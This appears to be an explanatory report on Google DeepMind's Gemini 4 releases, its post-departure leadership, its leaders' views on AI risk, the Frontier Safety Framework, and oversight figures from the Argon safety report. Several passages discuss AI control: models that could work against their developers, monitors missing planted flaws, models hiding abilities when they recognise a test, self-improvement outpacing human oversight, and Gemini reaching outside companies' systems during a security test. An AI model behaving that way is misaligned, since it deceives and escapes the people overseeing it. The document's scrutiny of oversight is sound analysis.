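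On 13 October Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which tests models on finance, coding, legal and tax work, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). When Neon launched five weeks later, it ranked second on the same index. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broader measure of ability, with a score of 61, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). Neon also ranked first on AutomationBench, a test by the software company Zapier, with 56.3%.

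Coding matters most here because weakness in it had delayed the flagship. *Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost* (Voss, 2026) reports that Neon led the Coding Agent Index with a score of 58.6. Google's own engineers reported that those using Argon submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. Engineers on Chrome, Google's web browser, used Argon to separate the core code that handles web pages from an old folder of about six million lines, and finished months of work in weeks.

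Google chose which of these results to announce, so they probably show the models at their best. Neon's score of 61 also depends on its highest reasoning setting, at which users wait almost a minute for the first word of an answer. That wait is tolerable for a difficult programming job but not for an ordinary conversation.

Even so, SemiAnalysis was wrong that Google had no chance of catching up. Google topped the Vals Index in October and the Coding Agent Index in November. But these results do not make Google the overall leader. Two models ranked above Neon on the Intelligence Index, and at the end of November 财联社 still described Anthropic as the company to beat.

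### Decisions made before the departures

In the November interview, Kavukcuoglu said that the departure of well-known researchers mattered but was fairly common in AI. He said the people who had left were still close friends, and that neither the lab's strategy nor its operations had suffered. He also said the recovery had not been sudden, because the team had seen six or seven months earlier where it needed to invest, and those investments were now producing results.

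Counting back from late November puts the decisions in late April or May 2026. Shazeer announced his departure in mid-June, and Dean and Vinyals stayed until August, so all three were still technical co-leads when Google made the choices that Kavukcuoglu considers decisive. He did not say who proposed them, but the people directing the models' design presumably played some part.

Kavukcuoglu also has a good claim to credit, because he was already supervising the models, but for the same reason he shares responsibility for the delay. Google fell behind on coding while he was, by most of the insiders' accounts, in charge of model development, so the August change did not bring in someone new to correct other people's mistakes.

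Sergey Brin may also deserve some credit for Gemini's recovery. In April, when Anthropic was pulling ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model, he urged hundreds of employees at a town hall to move faster. He had been telling key staff for several months that they needed to catch up, and he pushed resources towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Kavukcuoglu later named progress there as one reason for the recovery. The timing is consistent with Brin having helped, but Cai's account of his influence over resources rests on one unnamed source.

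The new structure probably deserves the least credit for Gemini 4. Hassabis mentioned the model by name in his 5 August memo, so it was already in progress, and Google announced Argon about eight weeks later. Kavukcuoglu's clearer authority may have helped the lab finish and release the models quickly, but it came too late to influence the main design decisions.

Gemini 4's success does not prove that Google can do without the people who left, because they were still on the team that did most of the work on it. If important decisions take another six or seven months to produce results, the first evidence about decisions made after August should arrive in February or March 2027.

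### Who decides now

A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions at Google DeepMind, according to 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026). Pichai can overrule him. Woodward still runs the app, but under Kavukcuoglu, and Hassabis advises them both. Kavukcuoglu said in November that he and Hassabis still worked together very closely, but acknowledged that Hassabis's attention had moved away from large language models.

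His authority over computing power is less clear. As Chief AI Architect he helps to balance competing requests for TPUs from across Google, and his own lab makes some of the largest. This may be quicker than negotiating with another executive, but Cloud's leaders could find that he favours his lab's requests over theirs. A serious dispute would presumably go to Pichai.

Brin has no executive title, yet he tests models, discusses technical plans and has a growing influence on Gemini's direction, according to the Financial Times. Kavukcuoglu works beside him in Mountain View and had his backing, one of Cai's sources said. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's recent involvement. Employees who disagree with Kavukcuoglu can appeal to Pichai, but they have no obvious way to appeal against a founder's informal advice, and Kavukcuoglu will have to answer for that advice if it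 turns out badly.

It is unclear who under Kavukcuoglu has taken over the co-leads' work. Hassabis referred to "the leads" in August without naming them, and neither he nor Pichai announced successors to Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer. The launch posts for Argon, Carbon and Neon carry only Kavukcuoglu's byline, which identifies the executive presenting the models but not the people who designed them. Google had already stopped distinguishing leads from other contributors in its Gemini 2.5 report. Kavukcuoglu may have divided the co-leads' responsibilities among several researchers or kept some decisions for himself.

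## What Gemini's leaders have said about safety, and what Google did

Koray Kavukcuoglu has the final say at Google DeepMind, but he has said less in public about the dangers of advanced AI than Demis Hassabis or Jeff Dean. His fullest statement was in a Financial Times interview in late November 2026. He said that leading the frontier was Google's top priority and that the company had never wavered on this. He said the long-term aim was still to be first to AGI, although nobody had settled what AGI would be. He gave recursive self-improvement much of the credit for Gemini's recent gains and faster releases. According to 财联社, he also said Google would never give up human oversight completely, because it might lose control of a runaway superintelligence.

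So Kavukcuoglu accepts that loss of control is a real danger. But his promise is weak because it sets no minimum level of human oversight. A lab could keep it by having engineers read every change to a model's code, or by having one manager skim a weekly summary of what the agents had done.

### The other leaders' views

Hassabis has warned about AI for years. In January 2023, two months before Bard opened to the public, he told TIME magazine that he would advise against moving fast and breaking things. That May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At Davos in January 2026 he said, when asked, that he thought he would favour a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. In September he backed Anthropic head Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

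Dean puts himself between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. In a February 2025 interview that he and Noam Shazeer gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that both camps treat the outcome as something that will simply happen. He wanted people to use policy and technical safeguards to steer AI towards uses such as education and health care and away from systems with unlimited control. He called safety an engineering problem and compared it to aircraft software, which engineers have learned to make reliable even though failure can kill. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), which Dean wrote with David Patterson, John Hennessy and others, makes the same case for steering AI and favours AI that works with people over AI that replaces them.

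The aircraft comparison is an encouraging example of what careful engineering can do, but it has a limit because engineers can write down what flight software must do and test the program against that description. Nobody can write such a description for a model that has to answer any question, and its developers did not write its behaviour line by line.

Dean has been more specific about the military and the police. In 2018 he signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, he wrote on X that mass surveillance violates the US constitution and chills free expression. The next month he joined other employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google had moved the other way in February 2025, when it dropped a promise not to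 build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. Dean was Google's Chief Scientist at the time, so this suggests that even a very senior researcher had limited influence over how Google would let customers use the models.

Shazeer told Patel that AI itself would solve many of the problems of control. He argued that analysing text is easier than writing it, so language models should be able to spot dangerous output from other language models. He added that Google had a business reason to work on this, since safety problems often limit what a company can release.

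His argument works best where the harm is visible in the text itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. It is weaker for a long program with a subtle flaw, which may be harder to find than to plant. A checker trained the same way as the writer could also miss the same flaws. Google does use some version of the idea. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on monitoring under the heading of AI control, the study of how to limit the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers.

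Oriol Vinyals has said little on record about catastrophic risk. In the four leads' conversation of May 2026, he came closest when he called testing "incredibly hard" and underappreciated. He said it is difficult to measure one ability in isolation, to predict the next breakthrough, and to keep test questions out of the training data. He was talking about testing how capable the models are, but safety tests have the same problems. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual or hide what it can do, and the Argon report has a section on this problem for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

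### Release, self-improvement and slowing down

The leaders disagreed most clearly about when to release chatbots. Shazeer left to found Character.AI after Google would not launch a chatbot he had helped build. He later said big companies saw too much brand risk to launch anything fun. Dean defended Google's caution in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. He told employees that Google had more reputation to lose than a startup if its answers were wrong, so it had to move more conservatively.

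Reputation is an odd measure of danger, because the blame a company gets doesn't always match the harm it causes. But Dean's caution at least slowed the release of a product that Google knew was unreliable. Character.AI offered the public the kind of chatbot Google had held back, and several families later sued it, saying its chatbots had harmed their children.

By May 2026 the difference had mostly disappeared. Dean said it had been obvious from the start that developers would learn where a model fell short once it was widely used, as they had with Search. According to The Transcript Desk, Kavukcuoglu agreed that Google needed to have something in people's hands, and that nobody should build intelligence "in a black box". Hassabis, who in 2023 had warned against moving fast, was by then praising the lab for shipping quickly. The people directing Gemini therefore no longer included a prominent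 advocate of holding models back until they were better understood, though this doesn't mean they had stopped caring about safety.

The leads' views on letting AI build AI differed mainly in emphasis. In the May conversation, Kavukcuoglu and Dean both expected to see more of it within a year, Kavukcuoglu "at least at the experimental level". Kilpatrick said that a lead who would once have asked a colleague to try an experiment and report back next week would ask the model instead. When Kilpatrick imagined a model running on its own for 30 days, Vinyals and Dean discussed the memory, hardware and speed it would need. Shazeer worried that today's software tools, which were designed for people, would slow agents down. He said an agent given a 30-day task would spend 29 and a half of those days waiting.

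Discovery Loop, the company Dean and Vinyals left to found, also plans to pursue self-improvement, so they did not leave in protest against it. Google's investors have a stake in self-improvement too, which gives a lab chief a reason to tell a newspaper that it is working. Jasjeet Sekhon, the lab's chief strategy officer, told a conference at the University of California, Berkeley, that self-improvement was a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on chips and data centres, The Information reported. Alphabet planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026, and its market value fell by almost $500 billion in a single day in October when the plan alarmed investors.

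Hassabis is the only one of the five with a clear public position on slowing down. Kavukcuoglu gave none in the November interview, as 财联社 reported it. His stated priority is to lead, but he could still support an agreement, because Google could keep its place if all the leading labs slowed down together. Slowing down alone would lose Google the lead, and nothing he has said suggests that he would accept that. Hassabis's answer at Davos also depended on other labs slowing down. Hassabis now chairs and advises the lab, while Kavukcuoglu decides how fast it goes.

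### What the Frontier Safety Framework requires

Google DeepMind first published the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's written rules on dangerous capabilities, in May 2024 and has revised it since. The framework defines what Google calls critical capability levels. Each describes an ability, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack, that could let a model cause severe harm if Google took no precautions. Google tests its models during development and sets an alert threshold below each level, so it should have warning before a model reaches that level.

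After a warning, the lab has to draw up a response plan. The plan can include tighter security against theft of the model and limits on what users can get it to do. Before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level, the lab has to write a safety case arguing that its precautions have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

The February 2025 version of the framework leaves approval to internal bodies, including the lab's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Everyone who approves a release therefore works for Google, although outside testers examine some models. It is unclear how the councils' authority fits with Kavukcuoglu's final say on major decisions. If the head of the lab can overrule the councils, they are in much the same position as Bard's reviewers, who had no power to stop a launch in 2023.

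Two of the levels concern AI research itself. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. In a report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it tracks both because either could raise the risk without the other. One danger is that progress becomes too fast for human oversight and governance to keep up. Google also conceded that these threats are abstract, uncertain and new. There is no record of past accidents to help set the thresholds.

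### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and risks. Fortune (2025) concluded that this broke a promise made at the White House in July 2023, when Google and other companies agreed to publish a report with every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety tests, including those for dangerous capabilities where disclosure was responsible, and significant limits on performance.

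Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on the Gemini models, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google had used the word "experimental" in a similar way for Bard two years earlier. The defence has some merit, since a company may learn things from a trial that belong in the final report. But within days of the launch, Google had given the model to everyone who used the free Gemini app. A release that large exposes the public to any risks the model has, whether or not Google considers it finished.

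The card came out in mid-April, about three weeks after the model. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google published a fuller version later that month. *Gemini 2.5*, the technical report, disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. The 2023 promise was meant to make this kind of result public, and people had been using the model for weeks before Google disclosed it.

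In August 2025, 60 British legislators signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a second set of promises. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies had agreed to be open about their risk assessments and about how governments and other outsiders were involved in them. PauseAI complained in its background paper that Google would not explain who was involved in the safety testing, even when reporters asked. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

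The legislators objected mainly to what Google had published and when. The reply doesn't address that objection, because a model can pass every test while the public waits for the results. Google's critics showed that it would interpret a promise to publish in the way that interfered least with a launch. They did not show that it had skipped the tests or that the delay hurt anyone.

Disclosure was also slow in another case. Gemini reached three companies' systems during a security test in May 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until Google confirmed it in September.

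Google documented the safety of Gemini 4 much better. On 13 October 2026, the day Argon went on general release, it published a post about the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The full 217-page safety report covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and has sections on independent testing. Google had also released the model in stages. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that trusted cyber defenders got it first, without the guardrails that restrict its use for hacking. That gave defenders some time to fix flaws before attackers had the same help, but it relied on Google to choose the defenders well.

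### What the Argon report shows about oversight

The report also has figures on how much of Google's own programming AI now does. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI did most of the work (roughly three-quarters) in about 44% of code changes in April 2026, and in 91% by September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

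If both September figures refer to the same set of changes, they must overlap a great deal:

91% + 88% − 100% = 79%

At least 79% of changes were therefore mostly AI's work but needed repeated human help, while at most 12% were mostly AI's work without repeated help. Engineers were still closely involved in most of the code in September.

It is harder to tell whether anyone was overseeing the AI in the sense that matters for safety. An engineer may step in several times to get the code working when an agent misunderstands the task or gets stuck, without looking for hidden flaws or asking whether the change is wise. A change that needed no guidance may still have had a careful review before anyone used it. Better evidence would be how often reviewers read the AI's code in full, how often they reject it, and how many planted faults they catch.

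The 88% figure also reflects only one point in time. Better models will need less guidance, and Google will want to give less because it takes up engineers' time. If people stay involved only while the models need help, their involvement will shrink as the models become more capable, which is when Kavukcuoglu's worry about losing control becomes most serious.

In its October report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remained involved even as AI automated some components. Seven weeks later, Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with better models and faster releases. Code is only part of AI research, which helps explain the apparent contradiction.

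Both can be true. In an invented example, a research project takes ten weeks, three for writing code and seven for training runs, waiting and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the project takes 7.6 weeks, a speedup of only about 32%. Even if the code took no time, the project would still need seven weeks. Shazeer described the same problem when he complained about agents that spend nearly all their time waiting.

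Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing something newer, since the safety report's figures stop in September and Google released three more models before he spoke. There is also a motive behind each account. A finding of significant acceleration would bring the lab closer to one of its own critical levels, which requires extra precautions, while investors would like to hear that the spending is paying off.

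Outside evidence favours the more cautious account. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, gave the early answer "No", based on a new test called InnovationEval. That answer is about full automation, which Google's acceleration level doesn't require. Researchers could stay in charge of every project and still find that the projects were coming too fast to examine properly. If self-improvement is now as important as Kavukcuoglu says, Google should find more acceleration when it assesses its next models than it found for Argon.
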